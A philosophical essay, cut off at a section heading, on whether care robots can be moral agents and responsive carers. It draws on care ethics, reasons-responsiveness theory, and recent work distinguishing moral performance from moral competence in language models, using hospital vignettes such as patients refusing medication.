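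Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, adds a requirement about responsibility. A robot is a moral agent if it is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, we can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some "intention" to do good or harm, and it behaves in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to another moral agent. It doesn't have to be a person. Sullins asks whether a robot in a nurse's position takes on the nurse's moral rights and duties. A robot that meets all his conditions would have both moral rights and responsibilities, though another possible answer is that we only imagine this because the robot looks human or has clever software.

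A pill dispenser fails the condition about intention, because a timer explains everything it does. A robot that runs on a large language model might meet it, since even its developers often can't explain a particular remark without mentioning what the robot was trying to achieve. Whether the robot meets the condition then depends on how much its developers know, so a better tool for inspecting the model could end the robot's moral agency without changing the robot.

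DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, also sets consciousness aside, but requires a body, learning, empathy and an orientation towards the good. Empathy here could mean detecting distress from someone's posture and tone of voice, as long as the robot can tell a person from an object before it tries to help.

### The makers' intentions

In 2006, Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who works on computer ethics, gave the best-known reply to proposals of this kind. She accepts that computer systems are not neutral tools, because designers build intentions into them and users add their own. But she argues that computers are moral entities and not moral agents, because they never form an intention to act. On her account, when the robot in New Hampshire prompts Brian Marquis to exercise, the relevant intentions belong to the people who built it and those who chose to have it there.

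Misselhorn doubts that the designers' intentions extend that far, because the people who built AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat some of the world's best Go players, could not anticipate its every move. This shows that the individual moves were not the designers' own, but not that the program had its own goal of winning. Johnson's argument can still hold if it is mainly about goals.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that even a robot with all the usual capacities of a moral agent would not be responsible for its actions, because having been engineered undermines its autonomy. Parents and teachers also shape people's values without asking them, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why engineering undermines autonomy more than upbringing does. Perhaps the difference is that engineers can set a robot's values directly and leave it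 no way to reject them.

### Functional agents without responsibility

Misselhorn defends a middle position. She starts from a standard account of action, going back to Hume, in which a reason combines a belief with an attitude in favour of something, such as a desire. For example, a nurse calls the doctor because she wants her patient to be safe and believes that the patient's breathing has slowed. A robot could have internal states that play the same roles. One would register the slow breathing, another would rank outcomes in which the patient is safe above the alternatives, and together they would lead the robot to call the doctor. Misselhorn calls such states quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. They involve no feeling, and they are about the patient only because programmers and users have given them that meaning. Still, she thinks they are enough to make the robot a functional moral agent.

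This is more demanding than the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which allows us to ascribe beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can predict well by doing so. Misselhorn objects that this lets machines qualify as moral agents too easily and treats them as black boxes, which gives engineers little idea of what to build. But she thinks that theories on which the mind is literally a computation over sentence-like symbols are too demanding.

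In Misselhorn's view, functional agents bear no responsibility for what they do, because responsibility requires free will and genuine intentionality. Their morality is also limited to cognition and whatever aspects of emotion engineers can model without feeling, and so far they can reason only about narrow domains. Their lack of responsibility affects how patients should regard them. When someone we trust lets us down, we feel betrayed, and that feeling presupposes that they were responsible. Misselhorn therefore prefers to speak of relying on a robot, as one relies on a pacemaker, rather than trusting it.

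If she is right, a robot can be morally competent without being a full moral agent. The repaired robot on the cancer ward would be an example. It could take criticism into account, as Malle and Scheutz require, even though it would not deserve criticism.

### The argument from sentience

Véliz rejects this middle ground. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray its friends, and feel neither pleasure nor guilt. Véliz regards algorithms as something like moral zombies in the tasks they have taken over from people. She also thinks that explicit and full ethical agents are really one category, because nothing can identify ethical problems and respond adequately without sentience, the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. One can reconstruct her argument in four premises:

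1. A moral agent must be accountable, and so must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, it must value something, so that the reason matters to it.
3. Only a being that can feel can value anything, or understand what it means to harm someone.
4. Robots and algorithms do not feel.

Robots and algorithms are therefore not moral agents. In *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, Ulrich, Demiris and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to hospitals. According to Penn Almanac's *Nurses’ Human Moral Agency Irreplaceable in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, they use the term "moral zombies" and argue that AI systems lack sentience, intentionality and accountability.

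Floridi and Sanders would reject accountability as a requirement for moral agency, since they think we can identify the source of a harm without evaluating it as responsible. Véliz answers that identifying something as a moral agent already means identifying it as a suitable target for praise or blame. She is probably right about how most people use the term. But if accountability is part of what "moral agent" means, its absence can't be an independent reason why robots are not moral agents. Someone still has to explain why a robot can't be accountable. The nursing article has a further problem, because it defines a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and answer for their actions, and the word "person" excludes robots before the argument begins.

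Véliz imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. In her view, the person's aching arms only trigger an instruction and give the robot no reason to help, because nothing matters to it. We can't persuade it with reasons, only reprogram it. Jen Semler, another philosopher, disagrees. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Semler notes that on the most popular theory, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not anyone feels it. If an entity believes that helping a stranger is right, desires to do what is right and therefore helps, it acts for a moral reason. This would also answer the objection that AI lacks intentionality, if quasi-beliefs are good enough. The contrast between persuading and programming is also weaker now, since anyone can change what a language model does by giving it a reason in plain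 words, though it is harder to say whether the model responds to it as a reason.

Véliz argues that a robot with no experience of pain can't understand what it means to inflict it, and that its values are just items on a list with numbers attached. Semler grants that such a robot would lack part of the concept of pain, but argues that it could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do, which is enough to work out its obligations. People often rely on this kind of knowledge. We can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. Véliz requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of every kind of pain. But she then needs to explain why experiencing a minor physical pain would help a nurse understand grief if knowing a great deal about grief would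 not.

Véliz also cites psychopaths, who can discuss moral arguments and may be highly intelligent, but feel no remorse. Semler replies that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their other problems with governing themselves rationally may explain their moral failure. Both readings are hard to rule out. Many philosophers regard a corporation as a moral agent although it feels nothing, but as Semler concedes, it consists of people who do feel, so it is a less useful counterexample than it seems. No known being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim that one could exist is somewhat speculative.

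Véliz admits that she can't prove robots don't feel, any more than she can prove it about rocks. She sees too little evidence that they do, and suspects that feeling may require a biological body, with a heart that beats faster and skin that sweats. Nobody has a reliable test for feeling, though, so a lack of evidence shows less here than it usually would. A language model's statements about its feelings don't help much either, because it learned to talk from people who have feelings. Her premise that robots don't feel is still a reasonable assumption about today's care robots, but it can't support a conclusion about every possible robot.

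Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that a robot can't be morally competent in Malle and Scheutz's sense. Véliz has a separate argument that might. She says machines pursue proxies for morality, such as not making people cry, and a robot with that instruction would never vaccinate a child. Programmers can add an exception for vaccines, but they can't foresee every exception. This is a prediction about how well robots will perform, so people can test it. The argument also has little to do with sentience. Semler points out that if morality doesn't fit into a rulebook, the problem is programming machines with rulebooks, and a machine without consciousness need not work that way.

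Ulrich and colleagues write that patients come to hospital to be heard, seen and valued by skilled professionals. That is a reason to keep nurses even if robots turn out to be moral agents, and it doesn't depend on any claim about zombies. It has less force where a robot would only replace an alarm clock.

### Who answers for a robot's mistake

Véliz worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, we will fail to hold the people behind them responsible and encourage those people to be reckless. Punishing a robot would be only for show, because it values nothing that we could take away. Moor suggests that we could hold a robot causally responsible and repair it. Repair may prevent further mistakes, but it does not help a patient who has already been harmed.

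A hypothetical ward robot reminds patients to take their tablets and reports refusals to the nurses. Most of the reports concern vitamins, so the nurses dismiss them, and over several months the robot learns to report fewer refusals. One night a patient twice refuses a heart drug. The robot reports neither refusal, and by morning she is seriously ill.

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does wrong and neither the machine nor any human is responsible. Misselhorn sets out the conditions Robert Sparrow gave for autonomous weapons. A gap arises if nobody intentionally programmed the machine to do wrong, nobody could foresee that using it would have this result, and nobody had control over it once it started. Nobody programmed the robot on this ward to keep quiet about heart drugs. But the manufacturer knew that it would learn from dismissed reports, and could have excluded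 dangerous refusals from that learning. The nurse on duty could also have checked the tablet herself.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the question of whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. In this case the designer still seems to be responsible, because they decided which parts of its behaviour the robot could change.

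The more likely problem is that several people are each partly responsible, and each could reasonably blame the others. The manufacturer let the robot treat a refused heart drug like a refused vitamin. The hospital didn't check what the robot had learned since it arrived. The nurses dismissed its reports, perhaps without knowing that it would learn from this.

A hospital might try to close this gap by assigning one nurse to monitor the robot as it acts on its own and to intervene when necessary. This is known as having a human "on the loop". Misselhorn doubts that it would work. People may be unable to watch a machine attentively for hours, and they can hardly question its decisions if all their information comes from it. She also thinks it is unfair to hold users fully responsible, because much of the responsibility, perhaps most, belongs to the programmers. She insists that humans must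 take responsibility in a substantial sense, but considers defining the control they would need one of the greatest challenges in machine ethics.

Ulrich and colleagues recommend that health systems use AI to support human moral deliberation, include nurses in design teams, and disclose when AI has produced a summary or a treatment suggestion. Disclosure would not have helped the patient with the heart drug, because the robot's mistake was failing to make a report. A nurse can question a bad suggestion she sees, but to notice a missing report she needs another source of information, such as a count of the tablets left in the cup.

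## Responsiveness to needs and to reasons

The robot that did not report a refused heart drug was, in a way, very responsive. It made fewer reports because nurses kept dismissing them.

People who want "ethically responsive" robots can mean two things. In care ethics, a carer is responsive if she looks at how the patient has received the care and adjusts it. In the philosophy of moral responsibility, an agent is responsive to reasons if it recognises the considerations for and against an act, and acts differently when they change. The ward robot was not responsive in either sense. It never checked what happened to the patient after she refused, and it treated a refused heart drug as no stronger a reason to call someone than a refused vitamin.

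### The four elements of care

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another and from the needs of particular people, rather than from general principles. Tronto (2016), in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, divides care into four phases, which she worked out with Berenice Fisher, and links each to a moral quality. Take a man recovering from a stroke who drinks too little:

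- Caring about is noticing a need, and it takes attentiveness. An aide sees that his water jug is still full in the evening.
- Caring for is accepting that one has to do something about the need, and it takes responsibility. The aide doesn't assume that the night shift will deal with it.
- Caregiving is the work itself, and it takes competence. She has to know how to give water safely to someone who has trouble swallowing.
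- Care-receiving is how the care turns out for him, and it takes responsiveness from her. She looks again and learns that he avoids water because nobody comes when he needs the toilet at night.

Competence here means doing the care well, which is much narrower than moral competence in Malle and Scheutz's sense. Tronto's example is knowing how to monitor a patient's blood pressure. A robot that could move patients into a wheelchair without hurting them would have some of this competence even if it had no norms or moral vocabulary, while one that dropped them would lack it, however well it discussed consent.

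A robot is responsive only if what the patient says can change the care. One that asks the man every evening to rate its service from one to five, stores the number, and brings the same jug in the morning is only collecting feedback. For Tronto, care is incomplete until it meets the need, and looking again often reveals new needs, as it did with the toilet. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, had already warned that an institution that presumes needs are fixed will probably get them wrong and do harm. She also warned against paternalism, in which carers assume they know better than patients what patients need.

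Pleasing the patient isn't enough either. Tronto distrusts satisfaction surveys because they assume a rational, well-informed customer who is free to choose, which may not describe a hospital patient. The man with the full jug might be satisfied with an aide who never encouraged him to drink.

Bennett argues against the claim, which he attributes to Tronto and two other leading care ethicists, Nel Noddings and Eva Feder Kittay, that the patient must also recognise the care as care. Patients in a coma cannot do this, and Tronto herself points out that they will not thank their carers. But a nurse who turns an unconscious patient every few hours can still check the skin for pressure sores and turn the patient more often if she finds one, so a patient's response can be purely bodily. This makes it easier for a robot to respond to patients, since a sensor can probably detect reddened skin more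 reliably than it can detect gratitude.

### Does a carer have to be affected?

Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, applies Tronto's four elements to robots and argues that when machines take on care work, attentiveness becomes sensing, responsibility becomes oversight, competence becomes optimisation, and responsiveness becomes adaptive feedback. A medication system can dispense the right drug at the right dose, but it can't judge whether the patient seems more confused than yesterday, or whether something is wrong that the data don't yet show. Responsibility spreads across designers, clinicians and institutions until no particular person treats the patient's need as theirs to meet.

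Kimani's central argument is that a robot only simulates responsiveness because it is not vulnerable. A nurse who watches a patient suffer may be moved or troubled, and this can change how she regards that patient from then on. A robot can register distress and produce a soothing reply, but nothing the patient goes through can affect it in this way. In one of Kimani's examples, a person with dementia becomes less agitated when a robot plays calming sounds. The robot works as intended, and staff may take the calm as evidence of good care, although the robot has replaced the work a human carer would have done with that person.

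Being affected could matter because of how it changes what the carer does next. A nurse who has seen a patient in agony after a missed dose may check his chart first on every later shift. Engineers could build a similar lasting change into a robot by having it give a patient higher priority for months after one bad night. They could also have it compare today's conversation with yesterday's and report any new confusion. Kimani replies that even an advanced system can't identify what it has never encountered. That is a reasonable worry about unusual cases, though nurses miss some of those too.

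Responsiveness could also matter in itself, because patients want to matter to somebody. A robot that feels nothing can't provide this by changing its priorities. Kimani cites research in which patients rated AI-generated replies as highly empathetic, but felt less trust and satisfaction once they learned that a machine had written them. The words were the same, so the patients must have valued something else as well.

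Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, explains responsiveness in terms of empathy, which care scholars understand as a felt acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability. Respess argues that if the appearance of emotion were enough, we might have to approve of sociopathic carers. Respess thinks engineers could make robots more responsive, but that the robots would have to learn through continuous bodily experience, as people do.

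*Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* (Andtfolk and Estman, 2026) draws on the nursing theorist Katie Eriksson, who based her account of care on caritas, meaning love, compassion and a willingness to respond to another's suffering. This "caritative" care has seven ethical categories: human dignity, the care relationship, invitation, responsibility, virtue, obligation or duty, and ethical freedom. Invitation means welcoming the patient into a respectful relationship. Ethical freedom is the carer's capacity to go beyond following rules and choose what is good for this patient. Andtfolk and Estman conclude that robots can support the conditions for such care, for example by improving safety or taking over routine tasks, but can't take part in it. On their view, a robot might follow a rule about closing the curtain, but it would have no relation to the patient's dignity.

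Much of this follows from the definition. If caring requires compassion and moral responsibility, a machine that has neither can't care, however well its patients do. Andtfolk and Estman defend this definition because they don't want to redefine caring to suit the technology. But a kind nurse at the end of a double shift might also fall short of their standard, and her patients would still be better off for her work. Andtfolk and Estman also hope that robots will give carers more time with patients, but that depends on the hospital, which might cut staff instead.

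Some philosophers are more concerned about the carers. Tronto observes that people get better at caring by doing it, so workers in women's shelters are more likely to spot victims of abuse elsewhere. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher whose work Kimani draws on, argues that caring has moral value for carers because it can help them develop virtues such as empathy. If robots took over too much of the work, carers might lose that opportunity. Kimani fears that nurses who monitor patients through sensors will gradually lose the ability to notice needs that the sensors don't cover.

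This argument is compatible with using some robots in care. A daughter who lifts her father six times a day may be too tired to talk to him, and a lifting machine could leave her better able to care for him. The argument applies whether or not robots are responsive, and a very responsive robot might make the problem worse, because the daughter would have less reason to visit.

### A patient who feels cared for

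Meacham and Studley argue in *Care is in the Air* that certain expressive movements create an "environment of care", and that care does not depend on what the carer feels. At a minimum, these movements must show attention to signs of vulnerability, be appropriate responses to them, and lead the person being cared for to expect that this will continue. A robot could in theory do all of this. In *What makes AI ‘intelligent’ and ‘caring’?*, De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2021) similarly understand affect as something that develops between people as they interact, not a process inside one person.

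Meacham and Studley argue that a lack of direct access to inner states is no reason to exclude robots from caring relationships. People have no such access to one another, but they still have caring relationships. They also have them with animals, which may not reflect on their own states at all. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because feelings that we can't observe directly may still matter to us. We infer them from what people do, and if we discover that a friend was only pretending to like us, we reconsider the friendship.

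They find their view compatible with attentiveness, competence and responsiveness, but responsibility is harder to fit. A responsible agent probably has to be open to sanctions, and sanctions may only work on something that cares about its own existence. They suggest dropping responsibility as a requirement and relying on the robot's predictable behaviour instead. A patient can count on a predictable robot, but predictability doesn't make the robot answerable if it fails to come one night.

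Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow raised the best-known objection to this kind of care in 2006. They accept that a robot can make people feel cared for, but argue that the feeling usually depends on a delusion, perhaps an unconscious one, that the robot has qualities it lacks. Meacham and Studley reply that the relationship is real even if the robot isn't aware of it, and that human carers pretend as well. A nurse may use a soothing voice to calm a frightened child, whatever she feels at the time. But the comparison is limited, because even a nurse who is faking her calm normally wants the child to be well.

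Suppose a woman in a care home tells her visitors that her robot cares about her. It greets her by name, asks about her grandson and lowers its voice when she is upset. Recently, she has started crying in the evenings. A robot like this might sit with her and play her favourite songs until she stops. A more observant one might also notice that she always cries after someone moves her from her chair to her bed, and call a nurse, who finds a fracture in her hip. At first, she might feel equally cared for by either robot.

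The robot that only plays music isn't responsive by Tronto's standard, because it improves the patient's mood without meeting her need. Meacham and Studley should agree, since music is not an appropriate response to a broken hip. So neither side can treat feeling cared for as sufficient. But Kimani would say the observant robot simulates responsiveness, while Meacham and Studley would say it helps create a real environment of care.

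Whether the robot deceives a resident depends on what she believes. If someone tells her it feels nothing and she says she already knew, the robot didn't deceive her. If the news hurts her, she had valued something the robot doesn't have, and the home should have told her sooner. In both cases, she is better off because the robot called the nurse.

It seems most useful to call a robot responsive in care if it attends to how the person receives the care and adjusts accordingly. An observant robot can do this without feeling anything. The wish to matter to someone is then a separate need. A robot can't meet that need by itself, but it could notice that a patient is lonely and ask her grandson to call.

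### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

The observant robot might simply have a rule to call a nurse when someone cries after a transfer. To say whether it also responded to a reason, we need an account of what responding to a reason involves. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed one to explain when people are morally responsible for their actions. Their account is useful here even if no robot is responsible for anything, because a robot might meet the conditions about reasons without meeting the other conditions for responsibility.

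Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, begin with a rough account on which a person has the kind of control that responsibility requires if the action comes from the person's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains that a mechanism is roughly the way an action comes about, such as ordinary practical reasoning. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the mechanism the same, change the reasons, and ask whether the person would choose and act differently. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which rules out hypnosis and secret stimulation of the brain.

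Their final version requires moderate reasons-responsiveness. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out its two parts:

- Regular receptivity: there are possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral.
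- Weak reactivity: there is at least one possible situation in which, with the same kind of mechanism, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If she would recognise that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was, she would not be regularly receptive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require less reactivity than receptivity because they think that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. Many philosophers have criticised this claim, and it is surely false of robots, because a robot's software might let it act on a reason to speak but not on a reason to stop its arm.

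An agent can also respond well to reasons in general and still miss the one that matters. Todd and Tognazzini imagine a man called Tony who can recognise everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except one person's. He may satisfy both conditions, but it seems unfair to blame him for slapping that person. They conclude that the agent must be able to recognise the reason actually present.

Kimani mentions a real device with a similar flaw, the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen. Researchers validated pulse oximeters mainly on people with lighter skin, and the devices systematically overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. A robot that relied on one might call for help promptly for most patients on a ward but too late for others.

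### Changing one fact about the refused antibiotic

We can apply this to the patient who refuses her antibiotic. At first she is mentally competent, she objects on religious grounds, and the likely complications are not too serious. A sensible robot would explain once what the drug is for, accept her answer and record it. Which changes to this situation should make the robot act differently?

Suppose a new sleeping pill has left her confused, but the infection is no worse. She refuses in the same words, but they may no longer express a decision she has thought through. The robot should ask a nurse or doctor to see her soon, and tell them if she refused for the same reason when her mind was clear. It should not treat her confusion as permission to pressure her into taking the tablet.

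Now suppose that she is lucid but the infection has become dangerous. Her earlier refusal was about a milder illness, so the robot should make sure that she learns about the new risk that day, preferably from her doctor. If she understands it and refuses again, her refusal stands. A robot that responded to both changes by insisting more would have detected that something was wrong, but not what kind of reason each change gave it to act.

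If the only change is that it is Wednesday instead of Tuesday, the robot should do the same as before. The same goes for a change in her accent, or in how she words her refusal if the meaning is the same. But designers can't make the robot always ignore the day of the week. If her religion requires her to fast on Wednesdays, the day matters because of the fast. She may be willing to take the tablet after sunset, so the robot should offer it then.

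A single correct change in behaviour doesn't establish a pattern. If the robot would call the doctor at a temperature of 39°C but not at 40°C, it is like a person who would recognise that $5 million is too much for a ticket but not that $6 million is. The robot could also be receptive to a reason without reacting to it, for example if it recognised the patient's confusion in conversation but kept bringing the tablet. It also has to act for the right reason, unlike a device that calls the doctor after a fixed number of refusals.

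### The dispute over language models

Many newer care robots use language models, so it matters whether these models can respond to reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) notes that some sceptics think current AI systems can act in accordance with reasons but not for them.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current models already show some reasons-responsiveness. The argument requires only the weak version, in which there is at least some alternative situation where an agent could recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. Someone who has to comment on a friend's mediocre novel faces a similar conflict and has to find a creative compromise. Sekatskaya argues that no exact algorithm can handle such situations unless the model can track people's reasons.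 If a model can respond to someone else's reasons, there seems to be no reason it could not respond to its own.

The last step needs more support, because a model might track what users want without having any reasons of its own. But tracking the patient's reasons would be most of what we want from a care robot.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models meet even this standard. A model calculates how probable each next piece of text is and selects one. Keshet argues that this process runs on statistical correlations, so the model doesn't evaluate reasons, recognise them as reasons or endorse its outputs as its own. On this view, models that generate intermediate reasoning steps before they answer are only repeating the same process. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no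 capacity to reconcile the two.

The point about statistics isn't decisive, because Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are about what an agent would do if the reasons were different, and a neuroscientist could also describe a nurse's brain without mentioning reasons. The inconsistency about promises is better evidence, because a haphazard pattern would fail the test of regular receptivity. But an inconsistent pattern isn't always haphazard. A good nurse may believe in keeping promises and still break one to stay with a dying patient. Keshet's demand that agents regard their actions as their own has a counterpart in Fischer and Ravizza's theory, but there it is a condition on responsibility, separate from responding to reasons.

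In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) provide some evidence about the pattern. They gave 12 language models, in 19 configurations, stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of unhealthy behaviour, such as heavy drinking or smoking. Some versions differed only in what this patient knew about the risks. The models held the patient much less responsible if the patient had not known, and the patient's knowledge influenced them more than it influences people. So a morally relevant change altered the models' judgement in an understandable direction.

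The models' decisions are harder to interpret. On a five-point scale, models and people held patients almost equally responsible for their behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42. But most people gave the kidney to the less culpable patient, while the models usually allocated it at random. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable moral commitment, because the models also said it would be unfair to allocate the kidney on the basis of behaviour, and longer reasoning tended to widen the gap. If the models don't consider blame a sufficient reason to deny someone a kidney, then choosing at random doesn't show that they recognised a reason and failed to react to it.

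Many current models therefore probably meet the weak version, which is not very demanding. Showing that they are regularly receptive would take far more cases. Neither result would automatically apply to a care robot, because its mechanism also includes its sensors and the software that controls its movements. The models in this experiment read stories that stated the relevant facts, whereas a robot has to find out for itself that a patient is confused.

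### One kind of responsiveness without the other

A feeding robot could be responsive in care but barely responsive to reasons. Suppose it slows down when the patient chews slowly, waits when she turns her head away, and checks that she has swallowed. It also learns which foods she leaves. Her reactions change the care, and she gets enough to eat. Then her doctor schedules an operation and tells her to fast from midnight. In the morning she is hungry, has forgotten the instruction and is happy to see the spoon. The robot feeds her because nothing in her reactions indicates that it should stop.

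A different robot could respond well to reasons but not to how the patient receives the care. The woman who refuses the antibiotic might explain that her religion forbids the gelatine in the capsule. The robot recognises that she objects only to the capsule and asks her doctor for a liquid version, which it would not have done if she had objected to all medicine. She agrees to the liquid, and the robot puts the bottle on her table and marks the task as complete. But her hands are too stiff to open the cap, she is too embarrassed to say so, and the robot never checks the bottle.

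The two kinds of responsiveness partly depend on each other. An unopened bottle is a reason to help, so a robot that recognised more of the relevant reasons would have to check what happened after the delivery. A robot that fully understood what the hungry patient needed would have to know about her operation. But a robot with only part of each can adjust every spoonful to the patient and still feed her on the morning of her surgery.

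## Imitating moral behaviour and responding to values

On every morning before the operation, the feeding robot behaved exactly like one that checks whether its patient may eat, so someone could have watched both for a month without finding a difference.

In February 2026 Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* about the same difficulty in large language models. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explains their central distinction in UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and has moral competence if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The feeding robot performed well for a month without being competent, because whether the patient was allowed to eat played no part in what it did.

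This definition is in some ways easier to meet than Malle and Scheutz's, because a robot could meet it without being able to blame anyone or apologise. How demanding it is depends on what "on the basis of" means. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) restates the condition as producing outputs "for morally appropriate reasons", a phrase we might use to describe a conscientious person's actions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. On a weaker reading, the relevant facts only have to affect what the machine does in the right way. Much of the dispute about imitation comes from switching between these readings.

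### Why competence is hard to detect

Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties, of which the best known is the facsimile problem. A model's good answer may come from reasoning about the case or from reproducing patterns in its training data, and the answer looks the same either way. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), nothing in the design of these models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning displayed in it. Tests written for humans make the problem worse, because the questions, answers and commentary are already in the training data. The models are also brittle. In one case that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words, so results from multiple-choice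 tests may not hold when a patient refuses care in ordinary speech.

Another difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations bear on a single case and can change each other's significance. Lying to one's wife is normally wrong, but usually not when one is planning her surprise party. Other facts, such as the day of the week, normally make no difference.

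Finally, moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. One patient may want her son to answer for her and think a robot rude if it insisted on hearing from her directly, while another would be furious that it had asked her son at all. Evaluators who want to know whether a robot responded to the relevant considerations must first decide which ones are relevant in a given home. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this problem of pluralism, and suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global initiative.

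For the other two difficulties, they propose contrast tests, which use new scenarios designed so that imitation alone will fail. Evaluators change facts in a scenario, some morally relevant and some not, and also vary the wording and format. As with the refused antibiotic, a competent model's answer should change only when a relevant fact does.

In the paper's own example, a sperm donation makes a man the half-brother of his own child. *Moral evaluations*, a set of slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a university class, gives two similar cases. A married man does not know he is infertile, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to keep it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's explicit consent and full disclosure. The family relationships are the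 same in both versions, so a model that merely associates those relationships with incest will label both as wrong.

But a model could also tell these two versions apart for a bad reason. The versions differ in several facts, so a model that reacted only to the mention of sex would give the expected answers without taking the deception into account. A better test would add a third version in which the father donates through the clinic and his son never finds out.

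### Two robots and the wrong leaflet

A hypothetical hospital can send either of two robots to patients who refuse an antibiotic. The copying robot learned from recordings of several thousand refusals, and it says and does what nurses most often said and did in similar conversations. The tracking robot checks whether the refusal is informed. It has a list of what the patient needs to understand (her illness, what the drug does, and what may happen without it), compares the list with what she appears to believe, and acts on the result.

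On Monday, a patient calmly says that she has thought about the drug and doesn't want it for religious reasons. The copying robot briefly explains what the drug is for, accepts her answer and records it, because nurses usually do this when a calm patient gives a considered reason. The tracking robot does the same because her answers show that she understands what she is refusing.

On Thursday, a different patient refuses the same drug, just as calmly and with more detailed reasons. She teaches the piano, the leaflet in the box warns of hearing loss, and she would rather risk leaving the infection untreated. However, the factory packed the wrong leaflet, and the warning is for another drug.

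The copying robot accepts this refusal, perhaps more readily than Monday's, because patients in the recordings who quoted the leaflet nearly always understood what they were refusing. The tracking robot finds that her belief about hearing loss doesn't match its information about the drug. It tells her so and asks the pharmacist to talk to her. If she still refuses once she knows the facts, the robot should accept her decision.

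The copying robot had learned to respond to articulate refusals, and an articulate refusal is a good sign that the patient is informed. As long as articulate patients are also informed, nobody watching the robots can tell which one is copying and which one is responding to whether the patient is informed.

In practice, the difference between imitation and response may be less clear. To predict what thousands of nurses would say, a model might have to represent what each patient believes, because some of the nurses were responding to those beliefs. A robot trained by imitation could therefore learn to track whether refusals are informed. "Imitation" describes how engineers trained the robot, which doesn't settle what it learned. Current models also seem to have some grasp of what matters. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared their analyses of moral cases with people's and found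 that the leading models identified most of the considerations that people did.

The tracking robot can also do worse than the copying robot. Suppose a third patient understands the drug but refuses it because her husband, who disapproves of doctors, is sitting by the bed. Her refusal is informed, so the tracking robot accepts it. The copying robot may have picked up many experienced nurses' habit of coming back once a visitor has gone. If so, it does the right thing without representing why. The tracking robot fails because it responds only to whether a refusal is informed, and a valid refusal must also be free from pressure.

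### The argument from reliability

Someone could object to the copying robot for two quite different reasons. One is that it will eventually make mistakes, as it did on Thursday. This argument has four premises:

1. Before a hospital relies on a robot, it can observe the robot in only a limited number of cases.
2. Different processes can produce the same behaviour in all of those cases, and some of them respond only to a sign of what matters.
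3. In new cases, the sign and what matters can come apart.
4. Care keeps producing new cases.

Good behaviour in the tested cases therefore does not, by itself, secure good behaviour on the ward.

The argument would be much weaker for a cash machine, which handles the same few situations repeatedly. Patients develop new illnesses, take new combinations of drugs, and have families who disagree in new ways. They also adapt to the robot. If patients learn that "I've thought about it" ends the conversation, some will say it whether or not they have, and the phrase will no longer be a good sign that they have thought about it.

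Rare cases are also easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mistake like the wrong leaflet lies behind one refusal in 2,000. A trial with 200 refusals has about a 90% chance of including no such case, and both robots would probably get the same score. A group of hospitals with 40,000 refusals a year would see about 20 of them. Adding randomly chosen cases to the trial raises the chance of including one only slowly. A contrast test in which evaluators give the patient a false belief would reveal the difference at the first attempt, but evaluators can only vary the considerations that occur to them, and they may overlook the same ones as the designers.

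This argument does not show that the copying robot is worse than a human, since a tired nurse might also trust the leaflet without question. The argument matters more when new cases come up often and mistakes could do more harm. It therefore applies more strongly to a robot that handles patients' refusals of heart drugs than to one that reminds them to drink water.

Haas and colleagues value moral competence partly because they think it is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. They also expect it to help establish public trust.

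### The argument from moral worth

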